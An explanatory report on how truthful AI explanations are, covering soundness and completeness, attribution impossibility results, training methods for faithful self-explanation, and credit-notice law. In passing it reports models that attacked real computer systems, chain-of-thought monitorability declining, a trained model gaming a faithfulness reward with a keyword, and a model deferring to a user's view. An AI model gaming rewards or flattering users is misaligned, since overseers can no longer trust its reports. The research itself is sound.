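Another approach is to train a model on explanations that researchers have already checked. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues (2025) used existing methods for studying a model's internals to produce the correct answers for training. The models learned to describe what a feature represents, how changing an internal activation would affect the output, and which input words had influenced the output.

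This addresses the main weakness of learning from human reasons. The location-only lending model would learn to cite location, because its training answers would come from interventions instead of loan officers' notes.

After Li and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of the same kinds. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This supports the idea that models have some privileged access to their own workings. Binder and colleagues also found an advantage for models predicting themselves, but the questions Li and colleagues used are closer to explanation.

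Fraser-Taliente and colleagues review work on models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which Karvonen and colleagues call activation oracles. The training answers come from the text behind the activation, such as the instructions the target model had received. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main criticism is that this training only works where researchers can find out the truth in some other way. The oracle therefore has to generalize from a narrow range of examples to questions nobody can check. It can also learn the mistakes of the methods that supplied its training answers. An oracle that can correctly report an instruction hasn't necessarily learned to tell whether the target model followed it.

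Models can sometimes report on their activations without such training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and the model could sometimes name it. But naming a concept again only requires identifying a state, which is easier than explaining what the state did.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems.

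One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehaved, including cases where they attacked real computer systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation led it to act.

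Researchers have struggled to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but have had more success translating activations into text. Anthropic now bases some monitors for its deployed models on tools that do this, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

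## Soundness and completeness as standards

An explanation can contain something false or leave out something important. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues treat these as separate failings. They call an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it truthfully describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). The terms come from logic, where a set of rules is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true.

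The explanation "your income and your location both counted" is complete for the lender that uses only location, but it is not sound, because that lender ignores income. If a lender uses both, "your location counted" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out income.

### One pair of words, several meanings

Other researchers use the same words for different standards. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) defines completeness as an accurate description of how a system operates, and calls an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. This definition combines truth and coverage. The paper contrasts completeness with interpretability, or how easily people can understand the description. A list of every parameter and operation in a neural network would be complete, but nobody could read it. ResNet, a popular image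 classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture.

Attribution methods give each input feature a score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls such a method complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes this as a complete accounting of the change in output. Shapley values have the same property, with the average output as the baseline. According to *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, one practical benefit is that the scores stay on roughly the same scale as the model's output.

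In *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023) call an explanation sound if it contains all the information the system uses to compute its output. They imagine one model that reads a patient's records and reports a few facts, such as abdominal pain, and another that calculates a cancer risk from those facts alone. The list of facts is then a sound explanation of the risk, even if the first model misread the records and the patient never had abdominal pain. This definition is closer to what Kulesza and colleagues call completeness.

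Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) define completeness statistically in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*. An explanation is complete if the input contains no information that is independent of the explanation and would help predict the output. They prove that an explanation is complete whenever someone could work out the output from it.

The lender's message "approved because your income is high" meets some of these standards, although the lender ignores income:

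| Word | What it requires | Does the message pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Every part is true of the system | No |
| Completeness | It covers the whole system | No |
| Completeness | It is accurate and lets people anticipate behaviour | It is inaccurate, but predicts 90 of 100 typical decisions |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | Yes, if income gets all the credit |
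| Soundness | It contains all the information the output depends on | No |
| Completeness | Nothing independent of it predicts the output | Yes |

The message passes the statistical test because the justifier writes it only for approvals, so anyone who reads it knows the decision. A circular message such as "Approved because we approved it" would pass for the same reason.

Jia and colleagues' definition is stricter, but it allows irrelevant information. If the lender's model is a network that receives both income and location, a list of both inputs counts as sound even if the network has learned to ignore income. Jia and colleagues took a network that predicts pancreatic cancer, cut its inputs from 5,427 to 83, and retrained it. Its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell only from 0.834 to 0.826. A doctor can be certain that the new network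 uses none of the other 5,344 inputs, but still doesn't know which of the 83 mattered for a particular patient. Jia and colleagues say clinicians trust the model more because the list includes known risk factors such as smoking and diabetes. Those risk factors make the list plausible, but it is sound because the network receives no other inputs.

### What helped people understand a music recommender

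Kulesza and colleagues tested their two standards on a music recommender they built. It found 15 listeners with similar tastes, chose artists those listeners played, and used 100 decision trees to vote on which songs to recommend. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had chosen each song.

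To vary soundness, the researchers changed which model the explanation described. The most sound version showed some of the recommender's actual trees. A less sound version showed a single tree trained to imitate the recommender, and the least sound showed a rule based on one feature, such as how danceable a song is. To vary completeness, they changed how much of the process the explanation covered. The least complete version showed five of the 15 similar listeners, while the most complete showed all 15, the system's confidence, and a flow chart of how the parts fitted together.

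The study had four groups of four or five people. One group got explanations that were high in both soundness and completeness, another got medium levels of both, a third got sound but incomplete explanations, and the fourth got complete but unsound ones. The researchers scored people's understanding from 0 to 10, based on how many correct and incorrect statements they made about the recommender.

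The group whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness had three of the four best scores. Most people in the group with medium levels scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected medium levels to work best. On average, people given highly complete explanations named 5.5 features that the recommender used and 4.6 that it didn't, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for everyone else. High soundness made almost no difference to these counts, so the researchers concluded that completeness mattered more.

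This conclusion is plausible, but seventeen people are too few to establish it. The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of soundness from that of completeness. Participants seemed to understand less about how the system chose artists when the explanations were sounder, but differences in completeness could explain this. The only group with low soundness saw highly complete explanations, while one of the two groups with high soundness saw the least complete ones.

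People also trusted unsound explanations less. The group with complete but unsound explanations gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one participant was puzzled that loudness kept appearing in the explanations. However, people couldn't tell whether an explanation was unsound or incomplete. Their ratings of an explanation's accuracy and coverage differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had all received a full list of its inputs.

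Kulesza and colleagues recommend explanations that are high in both soundness and completeness. If users find these too much work, the researchers suggest reducing soundness and keeping completeness. This may be fine for music, but it would be a mistake for loans. Their unsound rule came from training a simple model to imitate the recommender. If we trained a one-feature rule to imitate the location-only lender, using only features that loan officers normally discuss, the rule might well end up using income. It would then match 90 of the 100 typical decisions and give a false reason for all of them.

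### Nobody has an answer key

Kulesza and colleagues could vary soundness deliberately because they knew how their recommender worked. With a large neural network, nobody knows the true explanation in advance. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can't supply it either.

Researchers have often judged explanations by human expectations instead, which the textbook criticizes as confirmation bias. For example, some methods explain a classifier's prediction by highlighting parts of a photograph. One test of such a method checks whether a box around the highlighted area overlaps enough with a box around the object. If the classifier recognized a car from the road behind it, a method that correctly highlighted the road would fail the test.

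Agreement between models doesn't show whether an explanation is correct either. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers retrained a network from a different random starting point, the new attributions correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.52). They treat this as a lack of consistency, but the networks may have worked differently, like the two lenders.

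A better option is to create cases in which the answer is almost certain. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an experiment with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. When the captions were always right, a network would very probably rely on them, so a good explanation should point to the caption. Another option is to change the input, as in the tests that insert a word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that this doesn't require knowing what else influenced the model.

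### Scores that add up can still mislead

Completeness in the attribution sense doesn't require the scores to be true. When the location-only lender approves a northerner with a high income, its output is 0.5 above average. Attributing 0.5 to location and 0 to income is complete, but so is the reverse, although the lender ignores income.

Researchers therefore combine completeness with other rules. Jia and colleagues consider four:

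- Specificity: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of 0.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference from the baseline.
- Baseline invariance: if two baselines have the same output, they rank the features in the same order.

They prove that no method can satisfy all four. Their counterexample is a model that subtracts one number from another, as a lender would if it scored applicants by income minus debts. Suppose an applicant earns 3 and owes 2, in units of $10,000, for a score of 1. We can compare this applicant with someone who earns 1 and owes 1, or someone who earns 3 and owes 3, both of whom score 0.

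By additivity, we can score the income part and the debt part of the model separately. Specificity and completeness then give income all the credit for any change in the income part, and debts all the credit for any change in the debt part. This leaves only one possible set of scores for each baseline:

| Baseline | Score for income | Score for debts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 1, owes 1 | +2 | −1 | 1 |
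| Earns 3, owes 3 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

Income ranks first with one baseline and debts rank first with the other, so baseline invariance fails.

Jia and colleagues take this as a reason to abandon attribution scores, since the choice of a black, white or grey baseline image seems arbitrary. The result is less worrying for contrastive questions. The applicant did better than the person who earns 1 because of a higher income, and better than the person who earns 3 because of lower debts. Both answers are correct, and they differ because the questions have different foils. Baseline invariance is therefore the rule to drop, as long as the explanation states the baseline.

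In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found a more serious problem with using scores alone to tell how a model would respond to a change in one feature. They considered methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if each feature contributes to the output separately, its score is the same as if it were the only feature.

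A model with only one feature is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose three lenders give these chances of approval to people with five equally common incomes:

| Income | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $20,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| $30,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $40,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| $50,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each lender's average is 0.5. For someone who earns $30,000, completeness therefore requires income to have a score of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in all three cases. But a $10,000 raise would help this person with lender A, hurt them with lender B and make no difference with lender C.

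Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. For any way a model might behave near an input, and any score, some model has both. Someone who relies on the scores to distinguish two kinds of behaviour therefore can't guarantee better results than random guessing. If sensitivity is the lowest chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity the lowest chance of correctly ruling it out, then

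sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and flipping a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

The theorem requires a flexible type of model, such as a neural network, and a baseline that includes cases unlike the one in question. It doesn't apply if we know that the model is linear. It also covers only the worst case, so the scores could still be informative about the models people actually train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed individual features by up to 10% of their range. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

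Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the overall survival results. The scores may accurately describe how a case differs from the average, but we can't infer from them what would happen if we changed something.

An alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer with enough runs, but it can take many. Under certain assumptions about how sharply the output can change, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to find out with over 90% sensitivity whether small changes to a group of ten features matter.

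### A standard for contrastive questions

Describing everything a model does is usually hopeless, but answering one question about it may not be. To judge an answer, we first have to specify four things:

- the fact, such as approval
- the foil, such as refusal
- the range of altered inputs, meaning which changes we consider and what we hold fixed
- the level of description, such as the entries on an application form.

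Let D be the set of factors that make a difference, which for now means that changing one of them within the range turns the fact into the foil. Let E be the set of factors the explanation cites. Then

soundness = (number of factors in both E and D) / (number in E)

completeness = (number of factors in both E and D) / (number in D)

An explanation's soundness is the share of the factors it cites that make a difference to the prediction, and its completeness is the share of all difference-making factors that it cites. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* draws a similar distinction between requiring each feature in an explanation to have a basis in the model and requiring the explanation to include certain features.

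If we ask why the location-only lender approved a northerner with a high income rather than refusing, and allow any combination of income and location, only location is in D. Three possible answers score as follows:

| Cited factors | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 |
| Income and location | 0.5 | 1 |
| Location | 1 | 1 |

If we allowed only changes that keep income and location together, as they are for 90 of the 100 typical applicants, we couldn't change either factor on its own, so the scores would be undefined. The range therefore has to include some unusual applicants.

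Sometimes nothing within the range would produce the foil. The correct answer is then that none of these factors made the difference, and giving any reason would be unsound. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) covers this case in its definitions for explaining changes in how a program ranks arguments. Soundness requires an explanation to be empty when there is nothing to explain, and completeness requires it not to be empty when there is something to explain.

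The scores measure whether a factor affects the model's output, not whether it is related to the outcome the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that many popular methods give credit to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with that outcome. Suppose a model estimates the weight of a parcel's contents by subtracting the weight of the box from the total. The weight of the box may be unrelated to the weight of the contents, but changing it would change the model's estimate. The weight of the box therefore belongs in a sound explanation of the model, although it would be misleading in an explanation of what makes contents heavy.

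A high score also doesn't show that the explainer uses any information about the model. The justifier that always cites income scores 1 on both soundness and completeness for the income-only lender, but 0 on both for the location-only lender. We should therefore evaluate a method of explanation on several models that work differently. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the related point that when a language model's explanation omits a cause, the computation that produced the explanation may still have used it, and only an examination of the model's internals can settle whether it did.

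### When two causes are each enough

The lender from the earlier example approves northerners who have either a high income or a guarantor, and our applicant has both. If we change one factor at a time, only location changes the decision, so the explanation "location" gets a perfect score even though it omits that the applicant also needed a high income or a guarantor.

We can fix this by counting changes instead of factors. A change can involve several factors, as long as all of them are needed to produce the foil. Here, one change that leads to refusal is moving south, and the other is losing both the income and the guarantor.

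| Changes that the explanation says would lead to refusal | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the income | 0 | 0 |
| Moving south | 1 | 0.5 |
| Moving south, or losing the income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moving south, or losing both the income and the guarantor | 1 | 1 |

"Losing the income" gets a 0, even though the income and the location were together enough for approval, because what guaranteed the loan is a separate question from whether the approval depends on the income. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) roughly defines an explanation as something that guarantees the outcome in every situation under consideration, is connected to an actual cause, and includes nothing unnecessary. By that definition, "you live in the north and have a high income" could be a full explanation, but it would mislead an applicant who is about to lose a job and wants to know whether the approval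 depends on that income.

### When factors interact

Suppose a lender offers large loans only to people with high incomes and small loans only to people with low incomes. It approves a high earner who asks for a large loan. It would refuse if either the income or the size of the loan were different, but would approve if both were.

An explanation that only names income and loan size would get a perfect score, but it could mislead the applicant into thinking that a high income always helps, when it would rule out a small loan. The explanation also has to include how each factor matters and under what conditions, as in "Your high income helped because you asked for a large loan." Soundness should apply to the whole claim, not just to the name of the factor.

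Attribution scores don't solve this problem. If all four combinations of income and loan size are equally common, Shapley values give each factor 0.25. A second lender might have a chance of approval of 1 for a high income and a large loan, 0.5 for only one of these, and 0 for neither. Its Shapley values for the same applicant would also be 0.25 each. But if the applicant had a low income and asked for a small loan, the first lender would approve the loan and the second would refuse it.

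### When a true reason is too coarse

"We approved you because of your personal details" is true if location is one of those details. If the explanation only has to name sections of the application form, it scores 1 for both soundness and completeness, but the applicant learns almost nothing from it. *Signal or noise?* describes a real version of this problem. A method may highlight the T-wave, a bump in an electrocardiogram. The network could be responding to the T-wave's height, its shape or the length of the interval that ends with it, and a doctor would want to know which.

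One way to tell whether a reason is too coarse is to change the cited factor in several ways. If changing the applicant's location affects the decision but changing the date of birth doesn't, "personal details" is too coarse. Even "income" may be too coarse if the lender only checks whether it exceeds $30,000, and the explanation should then give that threshold.

A description can also be too detailed, such as one that attributes a prediction to the high activation of filter 2. The right level of detail depends on what the person could do with the answer. An applicant needs to know which entries on the form mattered, but an engineer who plans to modify the model may need to know about the filter. Evaluators have to choose the level before scoring, since otherwise they could always give a vague explanation a perfect score by picking a level at which it is true.

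### The cost of saying everything

A complete answer can be very long. Suppose a lender has ten requirements and approves anyone who meets at least six. An applicant who meets all ten would have to fail five to be refused, and there are 252 ways to choose those five. The sentence "you met all ten requirements and needed six" contains the same information as a list of all 252. This short version is possible because the lender follows a simple rule, but a neural network may not follow any rule that a person could state so briefly.

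Finding the complete answer also takes many tests. A form with 20 yes-or-no entries allows 20 changes to a single entry, 190 changes to two entries and more than a million changes in total. Checking soundness takes far fewer tests, because we only have to test the changes mentioned in the explanation. For free text, where nobody can list every possible factor, we can estimate soundness but usually can't be sure of completeness.

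Mucsányi and colleagues argue that no explanation can be both fully sound and fully understandable, because people need a simplified version of the model. This seems right for an explanation of everything a large network does, but it doesn't follow for a single contrastive question. If someone asks why the location-only lender approved them rather than refusing, "You live in the north" is easy to understand, fully sound and complete.

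They also warn that soundness isn't enough to make explanations useful. In one study they review, people saw explanations of an image classifier's decisions and then tried either to predict its answers or to learn its task. Standard measures of faithfulness poorly predicted which explanations helped, and in two of the three tasks the methods that scored higher tended to help less. This may partly reflect the measures, which are based on what happens when researchers remove parts of an image, but a true explanation can also be useless to the person who receives it.

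When an explanation has to be shorter, it is usually better to give up some completeness than some soundness. An applicant who reads "your location was one of several reasons" knows there is more to ask about, but one who reads "your income is high" has no reason to suspect anything is wrong. Gilpin and colleagues consider it fundamentally unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations. They want systems to offer more detailed descriptions as well as simple ones, and researchers to evaluate methods across that range.

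## Building and requiring better explanations

Developers can build models that people can read, or train language models to give truer reasons, instead of checking explanations afterwards. Governments can also require companies to give the actual reasons for a decision.

### Models simple enough to read

Suppose the location-only lender replaces its model with the printed rule "Approve if the applicant lives in the north." The rule is now both the computation and its explanation, so the explanation is sound and complete, and nobody has to test whether it is faithful. The rule may still be bad, but applicants and officials can see that for themselves.

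Jia and colleagues cite Rudin's 2019 argument that developers should abandon black-box models for inherently interpretable ones in high-stakes decisions. Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. This is convincing for explanations of a whole model, but less so for answers to contrastive questions, since an answer like "you live in the north" can be true without describing everything the model does.

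Rudin considers it a myth that simple models are less accurate on tables of data with meaningful columns, such as loan applications, though lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. Part of the reason is that when many models perform about equally well, forming what is called a Rashomon set, at least one of them is probably simple.

The cancer networks that Jia and colleagues built give this some support. Their networks for pancreatic and liver cancer both lost little accuracy when the researchers removed most of the inputs. The liver cancer network's AUC fell only from 0.926 to 0.922 as they cut its inputs from 5,610 to 86. The losses were small partly by design, because the researchers removed inputs one at a time and stopped once the AUC had dropped by 0.006. The small number of inputs left at that point is therefore more informative than the small loss in accuracy.

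But these networks are complex. The one for pancreatic cancer has two hidden layers, with 64 and 20 neurons, and up to 6,612 connections. A doctor can read the list of inputs but can't follow how the network combines them. So the case shows that a model can do without most of its inputs, but it doesn't show that a readable rule would predict cancer equally well.

Rudin's argument about tables is hard to apply to language models, since nobody knows a short rule for answering questions in ordinary language. One compromise is a concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. One network turns the input into named concepts, and a second model, which can be simple, predicts the outcome from those concepts alone.

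The guarantee then covers only the second step. Suppose applicants write letters, a language model rates each letter for "income", and a one-line rule approves everyone with a high rating. If the language model learned its ratings from past approvals that favoured the north, it might give higher ratings to letters that mention northern towns. The explanation "Approved because your income rating is high" would describe the rule accurately but leave out the influence of location.

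### Rewarding a model for mentioning what changed its answer

Human reasons are a poor training target because they don't depend on the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, from July 2026, replaces them with a reward based on the model's own behaviour:

1. The model answers a question, such as why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report.
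2. The researchers insert something, such as the word "secretly", and the model answers again.
3. The model explains its second answer.
4. A program checks whether the explanation mentions the insertion.

Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

The model writes 16 explanations for each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The insertion changed the answer in half of the training cases, so either always or never mentioning it would get an average reward of only 0.5.

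The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Some versions learned from random words and others from opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always suggested a wrong answer. The table shows the phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, before and after training:

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
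| Qwen, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The paper describes transfer to new datasets as consistent, but with random words the scores on new datasets stayed close to zero. Opinions may have worked better because, unlike random words, they contain a clue. The teacher's suggested answer was always wrong, so a model that gave it had probably been swayed. The model could learn to mention the teacher whenever their answers matched, without any information about what had caused its own answer. Including opinions that suggest the right answer would test this.

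Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. The paper's text reports that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, and interprets this as a sign that the model had learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure. But the results table gives 0.178 for the reverse case, training on opinions and testing on random words. For training on random words and testing on opinions, the table gives 0.057, hardly more than the untrained model's 0.038.

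A model can also earn the reward without disclosing any influence on its answer. In one example, a colleague's suggestion changed Qwen's answer about whether a cyclist was fixing his bike. The trained model wrote that the text didn't mention any repairs and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." The explanation got full marks because it contained the word "colleague".

The researchers measured each insertion's influence only once, before training. They warn that the model's decisions may have changed since then, so some of the improvement may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. They also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. On familiar datasets, Qwen's answers correlated with the truth at 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for opinions. Models trained this way still didn't mention the influences in their explanations,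 so detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills.

### Training on measured influence

Another option is to measure which words mattered and train the model to name them. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid each word w of a text x in turn and calculated how much this lowered the probability of the model's own answer ŷ:

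I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Researchers trained two versions of an older model, Tulu 2, to name the word in a sentence that most affected their answer, hide that word, or replace it with one that would reverse the answer. In "I hate waking up early", the word might be "hate" and its replacement "love". An explanation passed if making the edit changed the model's answer.

Training raised the larger model's pass rate on tweets from 14.0% to 25.5% when it named words and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it replaced them. The 25.5% is better than it looks, because even the constructed explanations passed only 30.4% of the time, since often no single word decides the answer. On news articles, however, training lowered the smaller model's pass rate for naming words from 24.8% to 19.9%.

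Learning to name words in tweets also raised the larger model's pass rate by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news. Learning to hide or replace words transferred poorly to new tasks. Transfer between styles was more consistent. A model that had learned only to name words in tweets also got better at hiding and replacing them.

Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had only learned tricks for passing the test. They found that the model trained on tweets picked words like "hate" in tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" in news, and took this as a sign of a more general ability. This is weak evidence, because a model that picked the most telling word for each topic would do the same without any access to what it had relied on. A better check would be to train the model on explanations constructed from another model's behaviour. If those helped as much, it would probably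 have learned about the task rather than about itself.

For the location-only lender, this method would give the right training answer, since hiding the location changes the decision and hiding the income doesn't. It would do worse with the lender that accepts either a high income or a guarantor. If an applicant has both, hiding either one changes nothing, so the model would learn to leave both out of its explanation.

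Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compared the words that influenced an answer with the words that influenced the explanation. They sampled five explanations for each answer and ranked the words of the question by their influence on the answer and on each explanation. The score is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [m(m² − 1)]

where m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of word i. They then trained two small Llama models to prefer the explanation with the highest score over the one with the lowest.

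In one example, a model answered "windy" to a question about sails. The best explanation, that wind fills the sails, scored 0.25, while the worst, which focused on calm seas, scored 0.08. Scores were about the same for right and wrong answers, so this kind of agreement is not just a by-product of accuracy.

Training improved the agreement without making the answers less accurate, and the gains carried over to other sets of questions. But a model trained with one method of measuring influence didn't improve according to another. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different things. If so, it is hard to tell whether the explanations became more faithful in general or only improved on the measure used in training.

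An explanation can get a perfect score for matching the influences on a decision and still be false. Suppose a language model decides loan applications by the applicant's location and writes "your income is high" whenever it approves one. Location determines both the decision and the message, so the influences match exactly, but the message names the wrong factor.

### Training reasons that predict the model

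Mayne and colleagues suggest training models for simulatability. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) did this for the reasoning that models write before they answer. They added cues to questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. Another model, the simulator, then read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. If the simulator predicted wrongly, the model being trained rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. Training made reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

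This worked well for cues. Before training, the simulator detected only 12% of the cases on sentence pairs where a cue changed the answer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Telling models to explain themselves faithfully helped much less.

In one case, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model noted her opinion but justified answering no by calling the offence minor. After training, it first reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and also answered no.

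That sentence lets a reader predict the model correctly, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model identified what had been influencing it. The sentence comes before the answer, so it may make the model defer to the user. Training could also have changed how the model decides, as well as what it reports. This still helps users, because the stated reason now matches the behaviour.

The improvement transferred to new cues and, in a smaller model, to three new datasets. It didn't transfer between cues and more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different object. When Hase and Potts trained models on these general changes, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning.

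Cues that argued against an answer were also a problem. One was a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts combine detection and false alarms in a single score,

G = √[(share of influenced cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly cleared)]

For Qwen3 235B, G rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one. The two kinds of cue changed its answer about equally often (22% and 18% of the time). A model that had learned to report whatever changed its answer should have improved on both. Hase and Potts suspect that the model has trouble with negation, but it may also have learned mainly to report when it was following a suggestion.

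For the lender, training on typical applicants would reward "your income is high" almost as often as the true reason, so the test cases would have to include many unusual applicants. Even then, training would only make true explanations more common, and a reader still couldn't be sure that any particular explanation was true.

### The duty to give actual reasons in the United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders that refuse credit must give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

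This duty still stands, although the government has changed related rules. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars about these notices, issued in 2022 and 2023 and withdrawn in May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circulars had warned that lenders can't excuse a violation by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The commentary makes no exception for complex models.

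The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended the regulation in April 2026. The amendments cover policies with unequal effects, discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, but not notices of reasons. They took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under the new rule, people can't use the Act to challenge a neutral policy just because it harms one group more than others. If the location-only lender mostly refused members of one ethnic group, a challenger would need evidence that the lender treated applicants differently because of their ethnicity, so accurate reasons for refusals would matter even more.

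The duty doesn't cover our northern applicant, because lenders don't have to give reasons for an approval. But if the lender tells a low-income southerner "refused because your income is low", that explanation is also plausible but false, and it breaks the rule. Giving "your location" as the reason would comply, even if the applicant can't see how location relates to repaying a loan. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of an acceptable reason of this kind.

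In terms of the earlier standard, the commentary requires soundness for every factor the lender names, but completeness only for the principal reasons. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the commentary. Lenders also don't have to explain how a factor counted, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the lender that accepts either a high income or a guarantor refuses a northerner who has neither, it can list both factors without saying that either would have been enough.

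The word "considered" is somewhat ambiguous. If a network receives income as an input but has learned to ignore it, a lender might claim to have considered income. The lender still couldn't leave out location, because the commentary forbids omitting a principal reason.

Lenders that use a points system also have some choice over which reasons count as principal. The commentary allows them to compare the applicant's points with the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and the points are as follows:

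| | Income | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Average near the pass mark | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 35 | 67 |

The applicant is 10 points short on income and 5 on debts compared with people near the pass mark, so income comes first. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 12 and 20, so debts come first. Both answers follow the rules, but the applicant can't learn from either that 15 more points from any source would have been enough.

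### The duty in the European Union

European law comes closer to requiring a contrastive explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. This right applies to automated decisions that significantly affect a person.

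The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The explanation has to be sound, since it must describe what the company actually did, but it only has to be complete enough for the person to understand the decision.

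For the low-income southerner, the two standards would probably work out like this:

| Message | US commentary | EU ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income is low." | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| "Your location." | Acceptable | Probably too little |
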